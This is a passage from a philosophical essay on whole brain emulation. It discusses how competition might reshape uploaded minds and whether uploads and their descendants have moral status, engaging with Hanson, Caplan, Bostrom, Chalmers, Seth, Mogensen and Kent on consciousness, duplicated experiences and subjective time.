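Bostrom distinguishes two ways the eudaemonic agents might lose out. They might lose their resources to more efficient competitors and die out. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling.

The same growth rates can lead to either outcome. If hardware is unlimited, type B in the example above never shrinks. After 753 rounds it has about 10^25 times as many members as at the start, although it makes up only 0.1 percent of the population. If hardware is fixed, so that the total can't grow, the same change in shares means B has lost 99.9 percent of its members.

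Bostrom doubted that eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever, and he thought the outcome would be disastrous even if enforced property rights let them do so. Their competitors would still reach unclaimed matter and energy first and use it for purposes that nobody values, when others might have used it well. The eudaemonic agents would also have to keep their own tastes. If a few of them in each generation came to prefer work to painting, the group would dwindle unless an equal number of workers came to prefer painting.

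Eudaemonic agents might survive even if their competitors turn to force. In ecology, when two species compete for the same niche, the less efficient one usually disappears. But Bostrom notes that uploads, unlike plants, can form alliances, and that advanced minds might be able to prove that their commitments are permanent. Some eudaemonic agents could then negotiate a place in the winning coalition before the fighting ended.

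### Whether competition would strip the mind down

Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a 1967 experiment that suggests how far selection can go. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220, because shorter strands copied faster. Sotala expects technology to similarly remove the conditions that make human traits useful, and applies the analogy to both of Bostrom's scenarios.

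However, the comparison omits the uploads' need to work. Spiegelman supplied the strands with everything they needed, but an upload must earn the money for its next copy by satisfying clients. If it discards whatever makes it good at contracts, it gets no copies, so how much of a human mind would survive depends on how much of it the work requires.

Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, expects a competitive economy to repair and adapt most human behaviours and mental modules, because they exist to have helped our ancestors compete. Breaks make workers more productive, apparently not just by motivating them. A wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help with those. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues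 more broadly that Malthusian competition produced human values. This is a fair answer to the claim that competition can only destroy those values, but it is weaker evidence that they would last, since the competition that produced them took place among creatures with bodies and children.

Alexander had already challenged this kind of confidence in his Slate Star Codex review. He argues that existing drugs can suppress sexual desire and sharpen concentration, and that an upload has no body to suffer the side effects. If a change goes wrong, the employer can reload a saved copy. He imagines a contract lawyer who starts to think about philosophy at work. Her employer raises the dose of her simulated stimulant until she stops, rather than deleting her.

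A reader of Hanson's reply added an economic reason to expect such changes. Suppose researchers find an edit that lets a lawyer do the same work with 10 percent less computing. If her running costs are 1,000, all of it for computing, an edited copy can work for 900, and clients have no reason to hire the old version. Researchers who collect 5 percent of the edited copies' wages can earn a share of a whole industry, so many people will look for the next edit. Hanson could still be right, because removing daydreams might make her a worse lawyer. But employers would keep trying different changes and would need to find only one profitable cut at a time.

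Bostrom conceded that abilities might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind. An arithmetic module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive module. He drew on the economics of firms, where the choice between doing a task in-house and contracting it out depends partly on the cost of making and supervising contracts. A lawyer can easily send a calculation to an outside module, but to outsource her judgement of whether a client is lying, she would have to convey everything she has noticed about him, which might take more work than judging for herself. Bostrom saw no compelling reason to be confident that human-sized bundles work best, because human minds may be efficient only given the limits of human neurons.

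*Ems evolve* separates two ways of losing a valued feature. If people agree that the feature matters and would lose it in one recognisable step, many will refuse to take that step. Bayesian Investor is more worried about losing it in a million small pieces. Someone who gives up a millionth of what she cares about to double the rest gains each time, but may eventually find that little of her is left. The post treats constant work as a smaller concern, since people could design minds that enjoy it. It also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that "what natural selection selects for is patience". A patient population might work hard until it had turned all the available matter into efficient computers, and then have no reason not to spend the rest of its time on fun.

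### Whether the first copies would be docile

Caplan thinks the winning type would be common from the beginning, not rare as in the example of types A and B. On Econlib he asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people available, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. Selection would then happen mostly when people decided whom to scan. He concluded that Hanson was wrong to predict upload society from the behaviour of ordinary humans, because the uploads would not be ordinary.

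In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, Bryan Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because their owners don't have to spend resources on forcing them to obey. According to Hanson's summary of the argument in *Caplan Debate Status*, most humans and their legal systems would not regard uploads as human, and humans would at first choose both whose brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies woke up.

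In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson agreed that a competitive economy would look for the most productive combination of people, mental adjustments and training. But he argued that the best evidence about such people comes from the most productive workers, past and present, and none of those he knew was robot-like. He had read dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none recommended the kind of docility Caplan described. Much of Caplan's criticism of the book depends on this disagreement. Caplan audited five random pages and judged the book 80 percent wrong. Using the same list of objections, Hanson got 63 percent, or 31 percent after excluding those that assumed robot-like uploads.

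Hanson accepted a milder version of the claim. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that workers in rich countries now accept more open ranking and command than most foragers or farmers would have. Uploads could be more submissive and harder-working than people today and still be recognisably human.

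Today's best workers are useful evidence about which minds do good work, but they can resign, and an owner whose workers can't might prefer a slightly worse lawyer who never argues to a brilliant one who needs watching. Hanson replied that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. That probably limits who volunteers, but it protects the copies less, since whoever holds the scan can run it again after the volunteer's expectations prove wrong. Caplan's prediction is therefore much more plausible if uploads are property than if they can choose their employers.

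### How long selection would have

The upload era may be too short for much of this to happen. Hanson expected it to last only a year or two of human time. If type A grows as fast as the economy in his book, doubling every month, a round of 10 percent growth takes about four days and the 753 rounds take more than eight years. After two years, A's share of the population would have risen from 0.1 percent to only about 2.4 percent.

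Larger differences would have time to change the population. If the slower type refuses to copy itself, the reversal takes about 145 rounds, or twenty months. So even a short era could fill the population with people who accept copying and low pay, though many of them would keep small, unprofitable pleasures. Lenders who chose candidates carefully, or researchers who sold useful edits, could make these changes much faster.

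Selection would continue after the upload era ended. Bayesian Investor thinks the upload economy looks unstable, because stranger minds are likely to change it, but argues that the worry about evolution applies in any world too decentralised for anyone to enforce strong rules. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the era would end when human-level AI became cheap enough to compete, or when people learned to modify brains substantially, merging copies or splitting off partial minds. The Mindless Outsourcers would need much the same techniques.

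## Whether uploads and their descendants would have moral status

Whether an uploaded lawyer would matter for her own sake depends mainly on two capacities, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky call sentience and sapience in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Sentience is the capacity for experience, including pain. Sapience is a set of capacities that come with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and acting for reasons. On a common view, a mouse has some moral status because it can suffer, and an adult human has more because she is also sapient.

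The argument that a faithful upload would have the same status as the lawyer herself has three premises:

1. Systems with the same functional organisation, down to a fine enough level of detail, have the same conscious experience.
2. The upload has the same functional organisation as the lawyer's brain.
3. Beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status.

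The conclusion follows if all three are true. Philosophers argue most about whether organisation is enough for consciousness, and least about whether equal minds have equal status.

### Equal status for equal minds

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose two principles about beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, such beings have the same moral status if they "differ only in the substrate of their implementation", meaning the material their minds run on. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same moral status if they "differ only in how they came into existence".

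The upload differs from the lawyer in both origin and substrate, so neither principle alone covers the pair. But both apply in turn if we imagine a third woman with an ordinary biological brain that a laboratory assembled from the same scan as the upload. She has the same status as the lawyer because they differ only in origin, and the upload has the same status as her because those two differ only in substrate.

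The usual argument for ignoring substrate is a comparison with racism. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, wrote that it makes no moral difference whether somebody runs on silicon or biological tissue, unless this affects functionality or consciousness. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the example of human cloning to argue that origins don't matter in themselves either. Even people who oppose cloning generally accept that a cloned child would have the same status as any other. A procedure that made a fetus develop without a brain would affect the child's status, but only because the child would have no mind. Neither principle implies that a computer could be conscious, so someone who thinks that only living tissue can feel can accept both.

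*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* reaches a similar conclusion from the principle that anyone who gives one being less consideration than another must point to a relevant difference that justifies it. It also argues that we would probably owe human-grade artificial minds more than we owe human strangers.

A being's moral status may depend on more than its own capacities. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, discuss the philosopher Mary Ann Warren, who holds that relationships can raise a being's status, so that a pet matters more than its own capacities would justify. Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, gives a severely cognitively disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced her could easily have produced someone with typical abilities. Neither view much weakens the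 case that uploads would have moral status. Warren accepts that certain psychological capacities are sufficient for moral status, so an upload with those capacities would have it even if nobody loved her.

Equal status also doesn't require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them.

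### Whether an upload has the brain's organisation

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules for how those states depend on earlier states and inputs and how outputs depend on the states. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. Dividing the brain into two hemispheres would be too coarse, while describing it neuron by neuron is probably enough. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share such an organisation and are in corresponding states. *Everything and More* describes the goal of whole brain emulation as recreating a functional isomorph of the original brain.

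It may be impossible for a program to be an isomorph of a brain. Chalmers (2014) notes in *Mind Uploading* that no program can be one if neurons do anything that a computer can't calculate. The neuroscientist Anil Seth raises a related concern in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), which is that digital computers can only approximate many continuous processes. One example, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain by diffusing freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, in an impractical number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging chemicals, so their signalling is hard to separate from their metabolism.

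A real upload would therefore be an approximation. It might still be conscious, since brains change with tiredness or fever and usually remain conscious. But nobody knows how close the approximation would have to be. The market would give little help, because clients pay for contracts. If a cheap emulation drafted contracts as well as a faithful one, investors would have no financial reason to care about any other difference between them.

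### The gradual replacement argument

Suppose the upload is a perfect isomorph after all. The best-known argument that the upload would be conscious resembles Moravec's surgery, in which a robot replaces a patient's brain while the patient is awake. In Chalmers's 1995 version, he has a headache and is watching a basketball game among shouting fans, with the players in bright red and yellow. A silicon chip replaces one of his neurons. It converts the incoming chemical and electrical signals into digital ones, computes a response, and converts it back, so the neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before. When a second chip replaces the neuron next to it, the two chips can communicate digitally. The replacements continue until no neurons are left, and Chalmers calls the result Robot.

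Robot behaves exactly as Chalmers would. If Robot feels nothing, consciousness must have disappeared at some point between Chalmers and Robot, either suddenly or gradually.

If consciousness disappeared suddenly as chips replaced a brain's neurons one by one, replacing a single neuron would end a vivid experience. Switching between that neuron and its chip would then turn the whole experience on and off. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because in the known fundamental laws of physics one quantity doesn't jump when another changes smoothly.

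If consciousness faded, there must be someone between Chalmers and Robot, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees pale pink where Chalmers saw bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of the crowd, and has only a slight twinge of headache. But his organisation hasn't changed, so he still exclaims about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He is conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks this is also implausible, since people who are attentive and thinking clearly can usually judge their own experience correctly. The remaining possibility is that consciousness stays throughout, and Robot sees the game as vividly as Chalmers did.

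Chalmers presents this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. In 2014 he added that partial replacement would convince most people in practice, because they would see friends and relatives with chips in their brains behaving normally. He may be right about what people would believe, but Joe would say he was fine whether or not his experience had faded. Anyone who doubts Robot's reports of consciousness therefore has little reason to trust Joe's.

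The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on biology, then replacing the biology will change it, and a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Block also disputes the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe. He says Joe's introspection is failing badly. Real patients with Anton syndrome resemble Joe, since they are blind but insist that they can see. But their brains are damaged, whereas every part of Joe's does its usual job.

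Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, offers a way to avoid both sudden loss and fading. Suppose that a conscious experience just is a certain pattern of activity across a brain, as water is liquid H2O. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it still counts as brain activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether the statue is a bronze, although it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Joe has his original, vivid experience, but he definitely has no other. It is then indeterminate whether Joe is conscious at all, so he is not a conscious person who is wrong about what he feels.

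This reply requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen answers that humans evolved gradually from single cells, so a sharp first moment of consciousness is also hard to accept. The reply also requires that parts of a brain produce experience only as parts of a larger whole. Otherwise, a surgeon who replaced only the visual neurons would leave Joe with experiences of sound and smell but none of sight, and Joe would again be mistaken about his experience. Mogensen has shown that someone who ties consciousness to biology can answer Chalmers, but this isn't in itself a reason to tie it to biology.

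### The case for biology

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program isn't enough for a mind. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that her written replies look fluent. She wouldn't understand a word, so Searle concluded that such rules don't produce meaning. According to Chalmers, Searle also noted that water pipes could be arranged in whatever organisation a theory required, and thought it obvious that they would feel nothing. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should feel something, and they do. We understand consciousness too poorly for either intuition to be much of a guide.

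A related objection is that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers agrees, because wetness depends on water and not just on how the parts of a system interact. But a simulated computer is a computer, and the forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really adds. So the question is whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition. Hauskeller (2012), in *Some Philosophical Assumptions of Mind-Uploading*, argues that we have little reason to expect an exact functional copy of a brain to have similar experiences, or any at all.

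Seth gives more positive reasons for thinking that consciousness is like wetness. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. On his account, perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals, and the brain improves this guess by correcting its errors. Some of these guesses are about the body, such as its blood pressure, and their main purpose is to keep the body alive. Seth thinks that emotions and moods, which feel good or bad, come from this kind of regulation. The regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves from the materials around them, as computers do not. In a living brain, it may be impossible to separate the program from the material that runs it.

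Seth draws further support from the idea of "mortal computation". A conventional program can outlast any machine that runs it, because engineers keep software separate from hardware and use energy to correct errors. Brains use so little energy that, if they compute at all, they probably don't work this way. Their computations would then depend on the particular tissue that performs them and would end when it died. This is a good reason to expect a digital upload to compute differently from a brain. But those differences would rule out consciousness in the upload only if experience depends on them, which is the point in dispute.

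Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, uses mortal computation to argue that either an upload isn't conscious, and there is no value in its continuing, or its consciousness belongs to it and not to the original person. The second possibility matters to anyone hoping to survive as an upload, but it doesn't reduce the upload's moral status. Similarly, Chalmers says that a twin who matched him molecule for molecule would have the same kind of experience but still be someone else. The lawyer's copies could therefore all have moral status even if she died in the scanner.

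Respondents to Seth have questioned how much of his argument depends on life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, points out that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and the unexpected abilities of very simple systems, make it unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could run on. An upload at subsistence has some stake in its own survival, since it must earn money to keep its hardware. Seth could answer that paying rent on a computer is very different from rebuilding one's own cells. He accepts that his arguments don't disprove the view that computation is enough for consciousness, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

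### Integrated information theory and the choice of hardware

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory makes an upload's consciousness depend on its hardware in a different way. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole. In a conventional computer, a limited number of circuits take turns calculating the states of billions of simulated neurons. Only physical causes count, so the simulated connections between those neurons are irrelevant. Supporters therefore expect such a computer to have almost no consciousness as a whole, however faithful the emulation. A machine that gave each neuron its own physical counterpart, with the same connections, might be conscious.

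If this is right, two copies of the lawyer could behave identically while only one of them felt anything. The substrate principle would not apply to them, because their experiences would differ. Competition would not favour the conscious copy, since clients couldn't tell the two apart and lenders would choose whichever hardware was cheaper.

Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it lets the amount of consciousness vary almost independently of a system's psychology. They think a good theory should help explain why people have the concept of consciousness and talk about it. An unconscious upload would talk about her feelings because of the same organisation that makes the lawyer talk about hers, so it would be odd if the lawyer's feelings had nothing to do with that organisation. This objection is strong for anyone who thinks our beliefs about our experience come mostly from the experience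 itself. Bostrom and Shulman expect the truth to be closer to theories such as global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when it is available to many specialised processes in the mind at once. They hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

### Status without consciousness

An unconscious upload might still have moral status. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness, and they cite Kagan's discussion of artificial agents that lack it. Preferences may not require experience either. If a preference is whatever best explains why an intelligent system pursues one outcome over another, then an upload of the lawyer has preferences even if Seth is right, because she plans for retirement and takes steps to avoid deletion. Deleting her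 could then wrong her on an account that bases moral status on agency.

It is hard to say which preferences count. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some ways of comparing preferences would give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. A theory could count a preference only if, for instance, the agent also wants to have it, or satisfying it affects the agent's attention and behaviour in certain ways. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could probably meet such requirements. An unconscious lawyer would also meet them, since she would still reflect on what she wants.

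A critic may reply that the upload's disappointment is only something she reports and acts on, like a company's failure to meet its sales target. Bostrom observes that people usually value corporations only for what they do for humans and dissolve them without regret. Someone who bases moral status on agency could answer that the upload's aims are her own, while a company's come from its employees and owners. This answer is weaker when a company consists entirely of software, as it might after many generations of uploads.

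### When a descendant stops being a subject

The gradual replacement argument doesn't show that descendants would stay conscious if they bought parts of their minds from others, as competition may push them to do. Each of Chalmers's chips does the same job as the neuron it replaces and has the same connections, but a bought language module may do its job quite differently and return only a finished sentence. Once the organisation changes, consciousness could fade without anyone being mistaken about it, much as it fades when people fall asleep.

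The only new problem an exact copy of a conscious upload raises is whether identical copies count separately. If an employer edits a copy to stop her from daydreaming, the two non-discrimination principles don't cover her, because her mind works differently from the original's. But she still feels things and reflects on her life, and humans also differ in how much they daydream, which doesn't affect their moral status.

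A copy that outsources arithmetic to a module is still a subject, just as an accountant who uses a calculator is. Losing language would be a larger loss, because the lawyer does much of her thinking in words. However, people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still suffer and enjoy company. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that a sentient machine without language would be more like a living animal than a wind-up toy. The lawyer would still have moral status, though perhaps less of it if the loss also damaged her ability to reason.

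How she uses a module that makes decisions matters more. If it suggests plans and she considers them, it is an adviser. If it reads her goals and runs her affairs without consulting her, she resembles someone whose trustee controls everything. She remains a subject if she still enjoys or dreads her days, but she has given up much of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky call sapience, because she no longer acts for her own reasons.

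Finally, suppose the decision module needs only a list of her goals, and she stops paying to run anything else. The modules may continue to draft contracts in her name for centuries, but all that remains of her is a file that doesn't think or feel. If moral status requires experience, the subject who had it ceased to exist at some point after she hired the manager and before only the list was left. An account based on preferences might still give her recorded wishes some weight, as people do with a dead person's will.

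A single module running alone is probably not a subject either. Bostrom compares it to a piece of brain that a neurosurgeon removes to treat epilepsy. Nobody thinks the operation wrongs the piece. This fits the holism Mogensen relies on, which holds that parts of a brain produce experience only within a larger pattern. But some theories locate experiences in activity within particular brain regions. If one of these is correct, a module that reproduced the lawyer's fear, perhaps run by a firm to assess risky contracts, could conceivably suffer without being part of a person. A module that did only arithmetic would give little cause for concern.

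Modules might also combine into a new conscious subject. Today's corporations don't seem to have experiences beyond those of their members, but their members exchange information slowly, and uploaded modules could exchange it as fast as parts of a brain do. If global workspace theory is right, consciousness depends on whether some part of the system still makes information widely available to the rest. A lawyer could buy modules to replace many parts of her mind and remain conscious if they all fed into such a workspace, but she could lose consciousness early if she replaced the workspace first.

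There may be no exact point at which a lawyer whose mental modules are being outsourced stops being a subject. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom Mogensen cites, argues that for some animals there may be no fact about whether they have the kind of architecture he identifies with consciousness. The lawyer could be a similar case when half her modules are gone. The firm might also keep her missing modules in storage, which could matter on accounts such as Kagan's, where a being's potential can raise its status, as with a human baby. Bostrom and Shulman add that a mere technical possibility isn't enough, or every boulder that engineers could turn into a powerful mind would qualify. The lawyer has a much stronger claim than a boulder because her own modules are ready to reconnect.

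### Degrees of moral status

Kagan thinks that moral status itself comes in degrees. On his view, the weight of an interest depends both on how strong it is and on the status of whoever has it. Suppose an hour of a certain pain has a weight of 10 for a human, and a stripped-down descendant has 0.4 of a human's status. An hour of the same pain then counts for

0.4 × 10 = 4

Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention an alternative on which status doesn't vary. On this view, it may be better to save a human than a bird because the human has a greater interest in continuing to live, not because she has higher status. The two views often have the same practical implications, since simpler minds tend to have simpler interests. They differ when a descendant has lost most of her abilities but feels pain as intensely as the lawyer did. Her pain would count for less on Kagan's view, but would have full weight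 on the alternative. It is hard to see why losing her command of contract law, or even her ability to plan, should make an equally intense pain matter less.

If moral status can fall below the human level, it may also be able to rise above it. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". Some philosophers deny that there could be one, because they think humans have full status, which nothing can exceed. Kagan thinks other beings could have more of the abilities that give humans their status, and would then have a higher status. Selection might therefore produce descendants with more moral status than the lawyer as well as descendants with less.

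Uncertainty about whether a being matters is different from partial status. Suppose an hour of a human's pain counts for 10. If an upload's descendant has a 40 percent chance of full human status, her hour of the same pain has an expected weight of 4, just as it would if she definitely had 0.4 of a human's status. But in the first case her pain really counts for either 10 or nothing, and better evidence could show which. In the second, further evidence about her consciousness wouldn't change the discount.

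### Too little status and too much

Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds that have moral status could lead to a moral catastrophe. They compare such outcomes to factory farming, and an example would be a million conscious lawyers whom everybody treated as office equipment. They also warn that respecting those interests naively could be a disaster for humanity. Humans might, for example, give up their land and energy to support a million programs that feel nothing. At the extreme, this second error could lead to the world that Bostrom fears, which has great wealth but nobody to enjoy it.

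Owners of uploads would profit from believing that their workers feel nothing, while anyone selling uploading as a form of survival would profit from the opposite belief. The uploads' own testimony would be of limited help. A faithful upload of the lawyer would say that she was conscious whether or not it was true, because the lawyer said the same of herself. An employer could also edit the upload to stop saying it, but her silence wouldn't be evidence that she felt nothing.

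Despite this uncertainty, one useful precaution is to avoid making minds whose status nobody can determine when a simpler tool would do the same job. Another is to save a mind's state instead of erasing it. Bostrom and Shulman propose this for early AI systems so that people can compensate them later, and it could work for uploads too. If later research shows that the lawyer's copies were conscious, somebody could restart them and give them the years they lost. If it shows that they weren't, little will have been wasted except storage. But saving a copy's state can't undo any suffering that took place while it was running.

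## How to count copies, fast minds and short lives

Even if the lawyer's copies have moral status, it isn't obvious how much welfare they have in total. A thousand copies might think the same thoughts at once. Some copies might experience a thousand years while their clients experience one, and many might exist for only an afternoon. Depending on how we count such copies, a building full of computers could hold as much welfare as one person or as a large city.

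### Whether identical experiences count once

Suppose an employer starts 1,000 copies of the lawyer from one saved state, in identical virtual offices, and a fault in the emulation gives every copy the same severe headache. Bostrom (2006) describes two views of such cases in *Quantity of experience*. According to Duplication, there are 1,000 headaches, while according to Unification, there is one headache produced by 1,000 computers. He asks how many experiences there are and leaves open how many people have them.

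An employer who believed Unification would see no point in repairing only 999 of the computers, since the headache would last until she repaired the final one. Bostrom finds it farfetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. Such copies may well exist, because cosmological data suggest that the universe is infinite, and in an infinite universe chance produces every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause any pain, because every pain would exist anyway.

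Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers with faulty instruments will measure 3.1 degrees. A reading of 2.7 is still good evidence, because far more observers get the right reading than the wrong one. But if identical experiences count only once, the two readings are about equally common, and neither is evidence of the true temperature.

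Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap small pieces between them until all the matter has changed places. No single swap moves a person across the table, yet someone who began at one end finishes at the other, so Zuboff concludes that this person was at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about persons, and that there are two streams of experience throughout, whoever they belong to.

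In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2017) considers good lives instead of pains, and is much less sure that repeats count in full. In Kent's example, Alice is 21 and terminally ill, and technicians can scan her brain and run the rest of her life as software. They could run that life N times, or scan N different patients and run each once. Every run of Alice uses the same random numbers, so her lives are identical, and no emulation affects the outside world or knows about the others. If each life has value V, both options are worth NV, and repeating Alice costs less because she needs only one scan.

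Kent describes two intuitions against this sum. The first, "replication futility", is that running Alice N times is no better than running her once. The second, "replication inferiority", is that the repeats add something, but less than N different people would. He finds it hard to escape the thought that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion individuals. He also says that if somebody promised him an extra year of life as an emulation, then told him they would run the same year again elsewhere, he would feel muted gratitude at best for the repeat.

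These intuitions are hard to justify by the usual appeal to diminishing returns. People value an eleventh orange less than the first because they get tired of oranges, but nobody in Kent's example gets tired of additional Alices. Kent may instead value variety separately from how good each life is. Someone could accept that every Alice has as good a life as the first and still think that a world containing only Alices lacks something. This would explain why futility seems more plausible for good lives than for headaches, since varied headaches are no better than identical ones. It would also give a believer in Duplication a reason to object to a future that Kent fears, in which an artificial intelligence told to maximise the number of emulated lives finds the life that needs the fewest resources and runs copies of it everywhere.

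Another reason for futility, according to Kent, is that there may be no sharp difference between running a program once and running it twice. One could describe every wire in a computer as two thinner wires lying side by side, and so describe the computer as two computers. Bostrom had considered nearly the same case. If somebody blocks the upper half of an ordinary wire, current flows around the obstacle through the lower half, so the halves can't carry out different calculations. If insulation separated the halves throughout the machine, each could respond to its own inputs. Bostrom thinks a second mind appears at this point, even if both halves happen to do exactly the same thing. On his view, a firm that ran each lawyer on two independent computers to catch errors would double the number of headaches its lawyers experienced.

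The change from one mind to two can be gradual. If engineers insulate one component at a time, a growing part of the experience exists twice. If the insulation instead leaks at random everywhere, Bostrom argues that there may be a fractional number of identical experiences, such as 1.78. A single computer with components that follow their rules only by chance might similarly produce 0.85 of a mind. If that mind were in pain, the pain would feel the same to it, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

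### When copies diverge

Working copies rarely stay identical, because clients give them different contracts. Suppose each of the 1,000 lawyers lives for two years, and they have identical experiences for the first T years. If Duplication is true, they have 2,000 years of experience between them, whatever T is. If Unification is true, the total is

T + 1,000 × (2 − T)

If the copies diverge after a minute, Unification removes 999 minutes from the total, or less than 17 hours. If they diverge after an hour, it removes about 42 days, and if they diverge after a year, it removes 999 of the 2,000 years. For copies that live only two hours, diverging after an hour nearly halves the total, from 2,000 hours to 1,001. So the choice between the two views hardly changes the total for long-lived workers, but it matters a good deal for short-lived copies that begin with the same briefing.

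Kent's discount would last much longer. He points out that a glitch that briefly changes the shade of one pixel in Alice's visual field can't turn a worthless repeat into a life of full value. If exact repeats add nothing, near repeats must add almost nothing, so the lawyers would still count for little after a minute apart. After an hour they would differ by a contract or two, and after a year perhaps by their friends and quarrels as well. Whether a year is enough to end the discount depends on how one measures the difference between two lives. The copies remain very similar if their shared childhood counts, but they may have little in common if only the time since copying does. Kent doesn't claim to have such a measure.

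He also warns that people could use such a measure to dehumanise groups they dislike, since human lives resemble each other too. He suggests that any sensible measure might treat any two living humans as infinitely far apart. His argument from continuity can also support the opposite conclusion. Two patients with almost identical headaches plainly have two headaches, and it is hard to believe that the second would stop mattering if the last difference disappeared. For suffering at least, this is a good reason to count every copy.

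### Whether a fast mind gets more welfare

Hanson expects the typical upload to run at about 1,000 times human speed. If she enjoys her work, she lives through 1,000 pleasant years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think this subjective time is the right measure of how much welfare she gains from living longer. The Vacchablogga post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) bases the same conclusion on the principle that two experiences have equal value if they feel exactly the same, so a fast run of a life has the same value as a slow one if the two feel the same throughout.

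In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen illustrates this view with a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record all her brain activity from birth to death, and engineers later run the record as a simulation. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Many people think Simone's life contains the same amount of pleasure and pain in each run, since she can't tell how fast the computer is. If clock time were the measure, a run lasting 50 years would contain more than 400,000 times as much pleasure and pain as one lasting an hour.

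Mogensen doubts the common intuition, partly because it is hard to say what felt duration is. It can't be a belief about how much time has passed, because someone who has six minutes of pain and thinks it lasted five is no better off for her mistake. On another theory, drivers report that time slows down in a crash because their thoughts speed up relative to outside events. But Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts run faster than the events around her. This theory also seems to imply that a fast upload has no extra felt time if her virtual office runs as fast as she does, because she would notice no mismatch.

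Another theory divides experience into separate frames, like those of a film, and measures felt duration by counting them. Some evidence for frames is that people looking at a spinning disc under constant light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience also seems possible, and that counting frames gives absurd results for it. If its whole experience counts as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second.

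Frames might still matter if the mind were unconscious between them. A faster mind could fit more bursts of pain into each second and leave shorter gaps. If a burst lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, closing all the gaps multiplies the time in pain by

(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x

If the bursts and gaps are equally long, the pain at most doubles no matter how fast the mind runs, and only because it fills more clock time.

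In Simone's case, Mogensen denies that experiences a person can't tell apart must be equally good or bad. In his summary, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he compares a steady pain lasting one second with one lasting two. Every moment of the short pain can be paired with a moment of the long one that feels exactly the same, but the long one is clearly worse.

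This example counts less against subjective time than it seems to, because in an ordinary brain the longer pain involves about twice as much activity, whereas both runs of Simone go through the same steps. A commenter on the forum thread *Welfare and felt duration* suggests a closer comparison, with two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, one at twice the speed. It is much less obvious that the slower brain suffers more. Mogensen claims only that confidence in subjective time is unwarranted, and doesn't claim to have proved that the slower brain suffers more.

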